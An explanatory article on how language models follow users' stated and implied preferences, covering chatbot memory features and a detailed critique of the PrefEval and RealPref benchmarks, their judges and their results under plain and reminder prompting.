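# Prompting Language Models to Follow User Preferences, Stated or Implied, One or Several

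## What it means for a model to follow a preference

Preference following is a language model's ability to fit its answers to likes, dislikes or needs that the user revealed earlier and does not repeat in the question. In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a user tells a chatbot, "I don't like jazz," and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where jazz is one of the main attractions. A reply that follows the preference leaves out the jazz clubs and still helps the user plan a good trip.

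A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are applications built around such models. The text that the model receives before it writes is the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt usually starts with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see, followed by the earlier messages of the conversation and the user's latest message. All of this has to fit into the context window, which *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response. The page compares the window to a working memory. Many of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens.

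The model's only information about a particular user is the text in its context window. The underlying model is the same for everyone, and the application resends the earlier turns with each new message. If the user's remark about jazz is missing from that text, the model can't use it, however the prompt is worded.

### Preferences and instructions

An instruction, such as "translate this letter" or "list five museums", names the task at hand, and the user can immediately check the result against it. A preference applies to requests that the user has not made yet and may never make. For example, a user might mention disliking jazz while complaining about a noisy neighbour. The user isn't requesting anything, and the remark matters only if they later ask a question to which it is relevant. Researchers call that question the query, and the unrelated conversation in between the gap. They measure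 the gap in tokens or in turns, where one turn is a user's message and the reply to it.

The New Orleans query does not mention jazz, so the model has to connect it to the user's preference, and an answer that would suit the average tourist is wrong for this user. Zhao and colleagues wrote their test questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference.

The line between an instruction and a preference is a little blurred. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, alongside "I'm vegetarian". The remark about Stan is phrased as an instruction, but it applies to future conversations, and a model can forget or misapply it just as it can a dislike of jazz.

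*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates topical preferences, which concern content, from behavioral ones, which concern style. A dislike of jazz is topical, while a wish for short answers in a dry tone is behavioral. Style preferences tend to hold across tasks, so a model that applies them everywhere will seldom make a serious mistake. Content preferences are harder to apply because their relevance depends on the task. The dislike of jazz matters for a trip to New Orleans, perhaps also for a restaurant with live music, and not at all for a question about tax. Some products treat style separately. Claude's "styles" setting, for example, changes only how Claude formats and delivers its responses, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*.

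### One preference in three forms

An explicit preference is a like, dislike or need that the user states directly. An implicit preference must be inferred by the model from choices, reactions, experiences or passing remarks. In a borderline example from OpenAI's post, a user says "I live near San Francisco" and ChatGPT should conclude that they want local options. This preference counts as implicit because the user states only where they live.

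Zhao and colleagues wrote each preference in their test in three forms. The explicit form states it in one sentence, such as "I don't like jazz." The second form reveals it through a choice in a two-turn dialogue. For example, the user asks for something to do on Friday evening, the assistant suggests a jazz quartet, a comedy show and a night market, and the user picks the comedy show and turns down the quartet. In the third form, the user reveals the preference in passing during four to eight turns about something else. For example, while planning a father's birthday, the user mentions that the last restaurant had a jazz trio and that the family left before dessert.

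These indirect forms leave unclear whether the user dislikes jazz, how strongly, and in which situations. Someone who turned down a jazz quartet one Friday may have just been in the mood for comedy. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) includes a prompt for turning stated preferences into implied ones. It tells the model writing the dialogue to convey the preference only through the user's responses and shared experiences, while keeping its strength and scope exactly the same. In everyday conversation, nothing ensures that a user's remarks show how strong or broad a preference is.

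### Four abilities and how each one fails

In their PrefEval benchmark, Zhao and colleagues divide preference following into four abilities. The model has to infer the preference from the dialogue, retrieve it from a long conversation, produce an answer that fits it, and do all this without being asked, which they call proactiveness.

If the user turned down the jazz quartet and the model took this for a complaint about the ticket price, that is a failure of inference. The model could repeat the exchange accurately and would still recommend a free jazz concert in a New Orleans park. In a failure of retrieval, the remark is so far back in the conversation that the model cannot repeat it even when asked. If told to respect the user's tastes, the model may answer that the user has not mentioned any, or it may invent one, such as a love of brass bands, and plan the trip around it.

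A failure to follow produces the oddest replies. The model notes that the user dislikes jazz, then recommends an evening at a famous jazz hall. When only proactiveness is missing, the model gives the usual tourist list, jazz clubs included, without mentioning the preference, although it would answer correctly if the user asked, "What music did I say I dislike?"

One bad answer often does not show which ability the model lacked, since the usual tourist list could equally come from a failure of retrieval or of inference. One check is to tell the model to consider the user's preferences and see what changes. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that fewer replies ignored the preference, so they concluded that the models had lacked proactiveness. Other errors then became visible, including replies that acknowledged the preference but contradicted it. Adding a sentence to the prompt can directly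 make up for missing initiative, but it helps much less directly when the model cannot find a remark or misreads a hint.

Newer tests point to weaknesses in more than one of the four. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that many models do not recall and follow preferences without a reminder when they write free-form answers. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), variants of OpenAI's GPT-5, now more than a year old, reached only 40% to 55% accuracy when they had to infer preferences from subtle cues. Models had by then become much better at handling long texts, which suggests that inference is a separate difficulty, though some of the errors may be failures of retrieval.

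### How preferences reach the prompt

In the simplest case, the preference and the query belong to the same conversation, and the model receives the preference as part of the history. This works as long as the history fits in the context window. Anthropic notes that chat applications may drop the oldest messages when the window fills up, and it offers developers a tool that replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Either dropping or summarizing messages could remove the preference.

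Standing instructions are a more durable way to state a preference. The user writes them once in the settings, and they apply to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* sets a limit of 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, and tells developers to use the system message for a similar effect. Anthropic lets users write instructions for a whole account and separate ones for a single project. Standing instructions are probably the safest place for an explicit preference, but the user has to anticipate that a preference, such as a dislike of jazz, will matter.

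Saved memories require less foresight from the user, because the application can write down what the user reveals. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, was a list of short notes. OpenAI says this version relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a version that maintains a broader summary of the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users can still switch back to the list. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, either on its own or when the user says "remember this".

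Assistants can also fetch material from elsewhere. Claude can search old conversations on request. Gemini, according to Google, can draw on past chats, the user's instructions and connected services such as Gmail and YouTube. ChatGPT searches the history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. So the system selects some of the material before the model writes its reply, and it may leave a note about jazz out of the prompt because it did not connect the note with New Orleans.

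### Who writes the memories

Users ask for very few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who obtained them under European data protection law and donated them to research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected user request, and only 84 followed one.

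Dash and colleagues identified requests by keywords such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The true share of unrequested entries may therefore be somewhat lower, though probably not by much. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also allowed for misspellings and included trigger phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They still classed 95.36% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as automatic. Both studies concern the older list of saved memories, which was no longer ChatGPT's default by September 2026. But OpenAI presents dreaming as a way to capture context without explicit requests, so there is little reason to think that users now ask for more of what the system keeps.

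Roughly 38% of the entries in this material record preferences in a broad sense. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, label the entries by the mental states they described. About half described at least one, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a label that covers preferences, wishes and goals.

Most entries stay close to what the user wrote. Given the user's wider history for comparison, GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries restated or paraphrased it, 14% followed from it logically, and 9% had weak support or none. One user asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been making a playlist for a friend. Saving the memory turns an implicit preference into an explicit one. If the entry later appears in a prompt, its wording doesn't show that it began as a guess, so a model that follows it faithfully may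 still be wrong about what the user likes.

A system can store a user's preference and still give an answer that ignores it. OpenAI tests, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The score does not show whether the remaining failures happened because the memory system did not supply the preference or because the model did not use it.

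OpenAI also published two answers to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT gave the usual sights. With memory, it planned the days around wildlife photography and required strong air conditioning in any hotel. It also moved the city's hawker centres (open food markets) down the list because the user dislikes cramped seating when alone, though a visitor to Singapore might want to go to them anyway. The preferences changed the order and emphasis of the whole plan, rather than only removing unsuitable items.

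### Four families of prompting

Even when a preference is in the context, the wording around the query can affect whether the model uses it. Plain prompting, which papers call zero-shot, sends the query with no added instruction about preferences. A reminder prompt adds a one-sentence instruction to consider the user's earlier preferences. Chain-of-thought with self-critique has the model reason in words before it answers, or check a first answer against the preferences and rewrite it. In persona-based reasoning, the model writes or receives a description of the user and bases its answer on that description.

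## How preference following is tested

To compare prompts, researchers use a benchmark, which is a collection of many cases like the New Orleans trip with a consistent way to grade the answers. *Towards Natural Personalization* describes PrefEval, by Zhao and colleagues, as the first benchmark for preference following. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) still uses it, among other tests, to evaluate an agent memory system.

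### How PrefEval builds a test case

A PrefEval case consists of a preference, a gap and a query. The benchmark has 1,000 preference-query pairs. Each preference comes in one explicit and two implicit forms, which makes 3,000 cases. The pairs cover 20 everyday topics, such as restaurants, hotels, fashion, fitness and pets, with about 50 pairs per topic.

Every query invites an answer that conflicts with the user's preference, such as suggesting the jazz clubs of New Orleans to someone who would want to avoid them. A user who finds historic hotels old-fashioned asks for the best hotels in Rome, many of which are historic. Another has a severe peanut allergy and asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand, where many dishes contain peanuts.

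To find such pairs, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 10,000 candidates. Human labelers, helped by models, removed queries that directly contradicted the preference, queries whose ordinary answer would already suit the user, and queries that lacked a necessary detail such as the destination. The researchers then had five models answer the queries without seeing the preference, and prioritized the pairs where the models violated the preference most often. About 3,000 pairs remained, and the researchers picked the final 1,000 by hand.

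The researchers chose questions that a model tends to fail if it answers without considering the user's preferences. Many everyday questions can be answered acceptably without considering them, so a score of 10% does not mean that 90% of a model's everyday replies would annoy the user.

Zhao and colleagues filled the gap between the preference and the query with randomly chosen exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens and 300 turns to about 100,000. In most experiments the preference comes first and the query last, so the model receives "I don't like jazz", then up to 300 turns of other people's conversations, then the request for travel tips.

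### Four checks and four kinds of error

In the main version of the test, the model writes a free-form answer and a judge model grades it. A judge model is a language model that scores the output of other models, and here it is again Claude 3 Sonnet. It answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply, each in a separate run with its own instructions:

- Does the reply violate the preference?
- Does it acknowledge a preference? The judge has to quote the sentence that does so. "Based on our previous conversation" is not enough.
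- Does it hallucinate the preference, meaning that the quoted sentence differs in meaning from what the user originally said?
- Is it helpful? A reply that first apologizes for not knowing the user's tastes fails this check, even if some recommendations follow.

Zhao and colleagues combine the four answers into four types of error.

| Error type | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Hallucinates? | Helpful? |
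|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Hallucinated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | – | No |

Preference-following accuracy is the share of replies with none of these errors.

Suppose a model answers the New Orleans query like this: "You mentioned that you don't like jazz, so this plan focuses on food and history. Start with beignets in the French Quarter, take a cemetery tour in the afternoon, and end the day with a concert at Preservation Hall." Preservation Hall is a famous jazz venue. Three of the checks are easy because the reply acknowledges a preference, states it correctly and gives specific suggestions.

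The violation check is harder to apply. The judge should answer "yes" if a reply goes against the preference without giving a reason or acknowledging the preference, and "no" if the reply acknowledges the preference and explains the conflict or how to avoid it. This reply acknowledges the preference but explains nothing, so neither rule quite covers it. The judge would probably still answer "yes" because of the concert, and the reply would count as inconsistent.

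Small changes to the reply would change the judge's verdict. If the reply left out its opening remark about jazz, the judge would label it "unaware". If it began "Since you love brass bands", the label would be "hallucinated". If it only asked the user to describe their tastes, the label would be "unhelpful". If it added that the hall is worth seeing from outside for its architecture, the judge could accept the whole plan.

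A reply can also pass by luck. A plan of only restaurants and museums helps the user and violates no preference, so it counts as correct even if the model failed to use the remark about jazz. Such luck seems to be rare. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were the only two models that Zhao and colleagues tested on all 20 topics with 300 turns between the preference and the question. Without a reminder, they averaged only 7% to 8% for explicit preferences, including lucky answers. Luck is more common in some topics than in others. On pets, the same two models scored 21% and 23%, perhaps because many ordinary suggestions for a pet happen to suit the user.

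Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's verdicts, chosen at random, by hand and found that 5% were wrong. They also compared the judge with human annotators on 100 evaluations for each form of preference. The two agreed on the final verdict in 97% of the explicit cases, and in 92% and 96% of cases for the two implicit forms. Agreement on single checks was sometimes lower, such as 88% on whether a reply to an explicit preference acknowledged it. A mistake on that check often changes only the type of error assigned to a reply, so the overall accuracy is more reliable than the breakdown by type.

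An error rate of 5% hardly matters when two prompts score 50 points apart, but it matters more when they differ by two or three points, especially if the errors favor one prompt. The judge is lenient toward replies that acknowledge a preference and explain the conflict, so a prompt that makes models talk about preferences may score slightly higher for that reason alone. It also isn't ideal that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the candidate questions, graded the answers and was one of the models tested.

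### Writing an answer and picking one

Grading written answers takes four judge calls per reply, so Zhao and colleagues built a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model gets the query and picks one of four options. One option fits the preference and three conflict with it, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Across six models, five methods and twelve gap lengths, scores on the multiple-choice and written-answer versions had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice version can serve as a quick substitute for the written one.

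Models score much higher on multiple-choice questions than on written answers. With plain prompting and a gap of about 3,000 tokens, the six models picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time, while only 10% to 17% of their written answers were acceptable. At 84,000 tokens, the two Claude models in the comparison still picked correctly in 53% and 46% of cases. A correlation between the two scores doesn't measure this difference, because it would stay the same if every multiple-choice score were 40 points higher.

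A correlation of 0.73 does not guarantee that the written and multiple-choice versions rank prompts in the same order. Some of the correlation probably arises because a longer gap between the preference and the question lowers both scores. Self-critique, for example, improved written answers, but in multiple choice the Claude models and the larger Mistral model scored lower with it than with plain prompting.

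Choosing an answer is easier than writing one, partly because the options can remind the model of the preference. A request for a travel plan doesn't mention jazz, so the model has to recall the user's earlier remark about it on its own. If three of four options are jazz events, the model only has to connect them with that remark. As Zhao and colleagues describe the task, the user also asks for the option that fits their preference, which works much like a reminder. Multiple choice therefore removes most of the need for proactiveness, the ability that plain prompting is supposed to test.

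Newer models show a similar gap. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of situations where a preference should guide the answer in one but not the other. Even when a model had picked the right reply in both situations, it usually used the preference in both of its written answers (72% to 92% of such pairs, depending on the model).

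### RealPref: a hundred invented users

PrefEval's users have no job or past and, in most of the tests, only one preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* introduces RealPref, a benchmark built around 100 synthetic users, each with a profile and a history. The researchers started from one-sentence descriptions in a public collection, such as "a die-hard fan of Tink who runs a music review blog". They had GPT-4.1 expand each one into a biography with dated life events, then generate preferences to match.

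Each user has ten original preferences and three "generalized" ones, which never appear in the conversations and which the model is supposed to infer from the others. There are 1,300 preferences in total. The researchers asked for unusual preferences that common sense would not predict, and ruled out clichés such as a dislike of fast food, because a model could get those right without knowing anything about the user.

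The original preferences appear in four kinds of expression, two explicit and two implicit. Applied to the running example, they might look like this:

- **Direct statement:** "I don't like jazz."
- **Contextualized mention:** The user asks for help with a dinner party and, a few messages later, says they don't like jazz and need other music.
- **Stylistic expression:** The user avoids words such as "like" and "prefer", and asks how anyone stays awake through a ten-minute saxophone solo.
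- **Experience feedback:** In one conversation the user plans to try a jazz club. In a later one they mention leaving at the interval, and in a third they describe a folk night as the best evening in months.

In experience feedback, no single conversation is meant to reveal the preference on its own. To check that the implicit hints were clear enough, the researchers gave people only the relevant conversations and a multiple-choice question. In a sample of 200 questions, people correctly answered 98% of those on stylistic expression and 96% of those on experience feedback.

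The full history mixes these conversations with others about the user's life and with impersonal filler, such as a question about a broken Wi-Fi connection. Its length ranges from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. The filler is also synthetic, unlike the text in PrefEval's gap.

RealPref uses Claude Sonnet 4 to give written answers three scores from 1 to 5, rather than a pass or fail. Preference awareness measures whether the reply mentions the preference correctly and uses it. Preference alignment measures whether the suggestions fit the preference. Answer quality measures how specific and useful the advice is, regardless of the user's preferences.

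The plan that ends at Preservation Hall would get perhaps 4 for awareness but only 2 for alignment, the score for a reply that includes something the user does not accept among other suggestions. The two scores are more informative than a single failing grade. Oddly, a good plan that leaves out jazz gets 4 for alignment but only 1 for awareness, because it never mentions the preference. PrefEval would pass the same plan, and many users would probably be happy with it.

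### The odd one out

RealPref also includes multiple-choice questions, but its researchers noticed that a model can sometimes guess the answer without knowing the user's preferences. One synthetic user avoids routine gym workouts and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing. She asks how to stay active, and the options are community dance events, group classes at a gym, a structured home program and a weightlifting schedule. A model can guess the first because the other three are all routine workouts.

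According to *Towards Natural Personalization*, this problem is unavoidable when the preference is a dislike. The wrong options all have to contain the disliked thing, so they resemble each other and the right one stands out. If the user dislikes jazz, the options for New Orleans might be a jazz brunch, a jazz club, a jazz museum and a boat tour of the swamps. PrefEval's options also include one that fits and three that conflict, so they are likely to have the same weakness.

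RealPref addresses this problem with a true-or-false question that combines the same query with just one of the options, for example: "Do you think a boat tour of the swamps would be the one for me?" Each query comes in two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong one. The model has no other option to compare it with, and a model that always answers yes gets exactly half of the questions right.

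The researchers then ran a blind test, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered RealPref's multiple-choice and true-or-false questions without any conversation history. It got 56.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. On the true-or-false questions it got 54.6%, close to the expected 50%. So a model could score well above chance on the multiple-choice test without using any information about the user.

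True-or-false questions don't leave good models much more room to stand out, though. When the same model saw only the conversation that contained the preference, it scored between 95% and 97% on both formats, so in practice both scales run from about 55% to a little over 95%. The advantage of the true-or-false format is that an uninformed model scores close to the rate for pure guessing, so readers are unlikely to mistake 56% for evidence of personalization.

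A blind run on PrefEval's options would show how much of its high multiple-choice scores comes from the same shortcut. Newer benchmarks build in this kind of check. Lu and colleagues showed a model each request and its four candidate replies three times, without the preference or the situation, and dropped the item if the model chose the preference-following reply more than once. *HorizonBench* (2026) has five models try each item without the full history, to find questions answerable from surface cues.

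Written answers avoid the problem altogether, and *Towards Natural Personalization* recommends them as the main task. They also separated the models more clearly, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini much further ahead of the others than on either type of question with fixed answers.

### Invented users and model judges

Language models generated all of the preferences in both benchmarks, and people checked and filtered them. The preferences in PrefEval are clear and firm, with users who "refuse" or "strictly avoid" something or have a phobia. Real users contradict themselves, change their minds and like some things only in certain moods. Filtering for quality probably removes many of the vague cases that a chatbot deals with every day.

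RealPref's conversations seem more natural than PrefEval's. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, evaluators found RealPref's version more consistent and plausible in 69 and PrefEval's in 13, with 18 ties. But RealPref benefited from newer models, and doing better than another synthetic dataset does not show that its users are realistic. Its researchers describe it as a controlled diagnostic test rather than a complete simulation of real users.

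RealPref's generalized preferences are the most doubtful part of the data. In one example, a woman enjoys street food and fusion cuisine, stays in quirky hotels and experiments with unusual makeup. The generalized preference drawn from these habits is that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent or experimental films. Plenty of people with those habits love blockbusters, but a model that avoided this inference out of caution would lose points.

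Scores from RealPref's judge correlated well with human scores on 100 answers (0.88 overall) and with scores from a second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 2,000 (0.86). The human graders were contributors to the project and used the same rubric. These correlations are good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as intended, but a user could still want something that the rubric does not reward.

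In both benchmarks, the judge's only information about the user is a one-sentence preference. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalized dialogue, found that the apparent value of personalization depends strongly on whether the evaluator knows the user. A judge given only "dislikes jazz" can check whether a plan contains jazz, but not whether this traveler would have made an exception for one evening in New Orleans.

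RealPref's main results also come from single runs, and a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The researchers repeated some tests on 30% of the data with two of their seven models, and the scores barely changed. GPT-5 mini, for example, got 81.5% of the true-or-false questions right, with a variation of 0.1 points. This suggests that averages over hundreds of questions are fairly stable, but scores on small subsets are less certain. PrefEval has only about 50 pairs per topic, so one answer shifts a topic's score by roughly two points. Zhao and colleagues also tested several of their stronger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, only on restaurant recommendations.

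Finally, both benchmarks contain only questions to which the tested preference is relevant. They therefore measure how often a model fails to use a preference, but not how often it misapplies one by using it where it doesn't belong. If a user dislikes jazz, a model that avoided jazz even when the user wanted a birthday present for a friend who plays the saxophone could still get full marks on both.

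## Plain prompting: what models do without being told

With plain prompting, the model receives the conversation so far, followed by the query exactly as the user typed it. The remark about jazz is still in the context, but no instruction reminds the model of it or tells it to personalize its answer. This is usually called zero-shot prompting, which is a little misleading because "zero-shot" normally means that a prompt contains no worked examples, and that is also true of a reminder prompt.

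Plain prompting measures whether a model uses a preference without being told to. It is also the condition closest to ordinary use, since someone asking for help with a trip to New Orleans is unlikely to add "and remember what I said about music".

### PrefEval's results after ten turns

Zhao and colleagues tested six models on all 20 topics of PrefEval. The models followed an explicit preference about 80% of the time when the query came right after it. With five turns of unrelated conversation in between, accuracy fell below 30%. The table shows the scores after ten turns.

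| Model | Average over 20 topics | Restaurants | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 10.7% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 5.4% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 15.2% | 8.9% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8% | 5.4% | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 3.6% | 39.5% |

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy falls below 10% at ten turns for most of the models. Only Llama 3 8B's average is that low among the six here. The claim fits the restaurant topic much better, where eight of the study's ten models scored below 10%.

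Larger models did not reliably do better. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, had the highest average, and Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly above the larger Claude 3 Sonnet. With about 1,000 questions, chance can move an average by roughly two points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The difference between the top and the bottom is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily show that Mistral 7B adapted its answers more to its users.

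### Why pets are easier than restaurants

Llama 3 8B failed every restaurant question but passed almost a third of the questions about pets. The six models scored between 2% and 5% on travel activities and between 15% and 37% on learning resources.

This is probably because some questions are much easier than others to pass by luck. One PrefEval user strictly avoids restaurants that serve gluten and asks for must-try local restaurants in Rome. An ordinary answer lists several places, nearly all of which serve pasta, so it almost always fails. Another user has a phobia of birds and asks for a good interactive pet for an apartment. An ordinary answer might suggest a cat, a small dog or a guinea pig, and it passes unless it also suggests a bird, such as a parakeet.

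Claude 3 Sonnet's scores support this explanation. On pets it scored 20.9% after both ten turns and 300. If its good answers had depended on the user's remark, the score should have dropped as more turns followed the remark. Averaged over all topics, the two Claude 3 models scored 7% to 8% after 300 turns, down from 13% and 16% after ten. If the scores after 300 turns are mostly luck, luck also accounts for roughly half of these models' successes after ten.

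Zhao and colleagues favored pairs that models often got wrong, but they may have had to accept some easier ones to fill the pets topic.

Models are unlikely to follow restaurant preferences by luck, so this topic is a stricter test than the average. Zhao and colleagues used it to test the strongest models of the time. After ten turns, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7%, about the same as the weaker models in the table, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 50%. They warn that the comparison may not be fair, because o1-preview uses extra computation to reason before it answers. The test had only about 50 questions, so o1-preview's score is uncertain by more than ten points, but its lead over the other three is far too large to be chance.

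### A failure of initiative

Under plain prompting, most of the failures Zhao and colleagues analyzed were of the "unaware" type. A model that doesn't act on preferences unless told to would give such answers, but so would one that lost or misread the user's remark.

Adding a one-sentence reminder provides better evidence. The reminder contains no information about jazz, so a model that now avoids jazz can evidently find the user's remark and understand it. With the reminder, five of the six models scored between 85% and 99% after ten turns, and GPT-4o went from 7% to 98% on restaurants. These models already had most of what they needed to give a good answer but didn't use it under plain prompting.

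The argument is weaker for some models. Even with the reminder, Llama 3 70B reached only 46%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 45% on restaurants, so the lack of a reminder probably doesn't fully explain their failures. A reminder may also make retrieval easier by indicating what kind of remark to look for.

Zhao and colleagues provide further support with a training experiment. They had Mistral 7B answer PrefEval questions with a reminder and no gap. They then trained it on those answers with the reminder removed and, in some versions, five or ten unrelated turns inserted. Training covered 80% of the topics. On the rest, the trained model did better with plain prompting than the original did with any of the other methods, including retrieval, which places the most relevant past exchanges next to the query.

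The model had written the training answers itself, so they can't have contained much that it was unable to produce before. But they could teach it the habit of answering as if someone had just mentioned the user's preferences. After training, the model also gave more weight to the preference in its context while writing, by up to about 5%.

It is less clear why so few unrelated turns matter so much, but the filler may be partly responsible. In the borrowed conversations that fill PrefEval's gap, a model can usually answer a new question without looking back at old topics. When the query arrives, the context already contains several such answers, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. The filler may also make it less obvious that the person who dislikes jazz is the one now asking about New Orleans. The drop might be less steep in a conversation with one real user,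 whose messages are more closely connected.

### From GPT-5 to the current models

The models in PrefEval's original study are now outdated, and newer ones differ much more in what they do by default. In the RealPref tests in *Towards Natural Personalization*, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025, clearly outperformed the other models with plain prompting. On a repeated set of true-or-false questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9% right, about 14 percentage points below GPT-5 mini. The lead was wider in written answers, where a model has to bring in the preference by itself.

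RealPref also varied how clearly users expressed their preferences. The two GPT-5 models did significantly better when the preference was explicit than when it was implicit. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, the form of expression made no significant difference. RealPref suggests that these two models don't look for preferences when they write freely, so they do equally badly however plainly the user states one.

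DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were in between. They did better when the user stated a preference directly, as in "I don't like jazz", than when the user only hinted at it. An explicit preference mentioned in the middle of another topic helped them no more than a hint. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is newer than GPT-5 and has a reasoning mode, so neither a recent release nor the ability to reason guarantees that a model will act on preferences without being told to.

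Small open models have improved too, though they still miss many preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a PrefEval score of 44.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. This score averages explicit and implicit preferences, so it isn't directly comparable with Mistral 7B's 17.4%. Training the model without human labels, by rewarding whichever of its answers the conversation supported best, raised the score to 75.4%. As with Mistral 7B, extra training brought a large gain on the same kind of question, which suggests that a low default score is not a fixed limit of a small model.

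Frontier models from 2026 seem far more likely than GPT-4o to apply a user's preferences without being told to. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra usually worked a preference into their written answers even where it didn't belong. This is almost the opposite of the failure PrefEval found.

These models still make many mistakes about users, and lack of initiative is not the only cause. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on daily logs from 42 real people, expanded with synthetic events. From each log, the model had to predict the person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. These questions ask about preferences directly, so answering them requires no initiative, yet the best model got only 55.0% right from the full log, against 25% for random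 guessing. A current model may well try to take an unstated preference into account and still get it wrong.

### Where to put the preference

A user or developer can also move the preference without changing the query, for instance into the system prompt or a saved memory. PrefEval's early drop is an effect of position, since the same sentence works far better directly before the query than five turns earlier. But a system prompt usually comes at the very beginning of the context, even further from the query than the original remark. If moving the preference there helps, this is more likely because it appears as a standing instruction, without the surrounding conversation.

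The cleanest test would move the sentence stating a preference from the conversation to the system prompt and change nothing else. Studies of memory systems come close, but they also change the wording of the preference, the length of the context or both.

*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* tests PrefEval's explicit preferences with 50 unrelated turns, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. With the whole conversation in its context, the model scored 32.4%. Three systems that keep compact notes about the user raised this to 57.6–64.2%. Systems trained to choose what to write down did better still, scoring up to 89.2%, but that gain comes partly from the training. A short set of notes seems much easier to use than a long conversation, at least for a weak model.

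RealPref tried something similar with Qwen3-235B, one of the models that seemed to ignore preferences by default. It placed either retrieved exchanges or notes from Mem0, a memory system, next to the query. When preferences were directly stated, the model scored about 4.5 out of 5 for awareness, even in a context of 142,000 tokens. But the prompt for the retrieved exchanges also told the model to recall the user's preference, so the score can't be attributed to the new position alone.

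Other results are less favorable to memory systems. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests preferences about how to carry out a task, and whether a model transfers them from one task to another. Giving the model the user's history improved its scores, but replacing the history with a condensed list of preferences did not reliably improve them further, and Mem0 brought no consistent gain either. When the list was written as commands, it worked about as well as the full history and carried the same risk that the model would make up evidence about the user. When it was written as conditional rules, it sometimes kept the model from using a preference where it should have.

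*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. Hayashi and Shin gave GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 180 multiple-choice questions with different versions of a user's history.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 43.3% | 54.4% |
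| General summary, about 5% of the length | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Both models scored 15.6 points higher with only the relevant passage than with the full history. The prompt told them to choose the reply that best fits the user, so the gain doesn't reflect greater initiative. The irrelevant parts of the history apparently made the preference harder to find or use.

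In practice, an application cannot identify which passage a future question will require. The general summary is closer to what a memory system can offer, and it did no better than the full history. The model that wrote it was not given the question, so it could not select details for their relevance to it. One user, for example, preferred modern synthetic skincare to traditional remedies but talked mostly about art. The summary described the art in detail and left out the skincare preference, and both models then got the question wrong.

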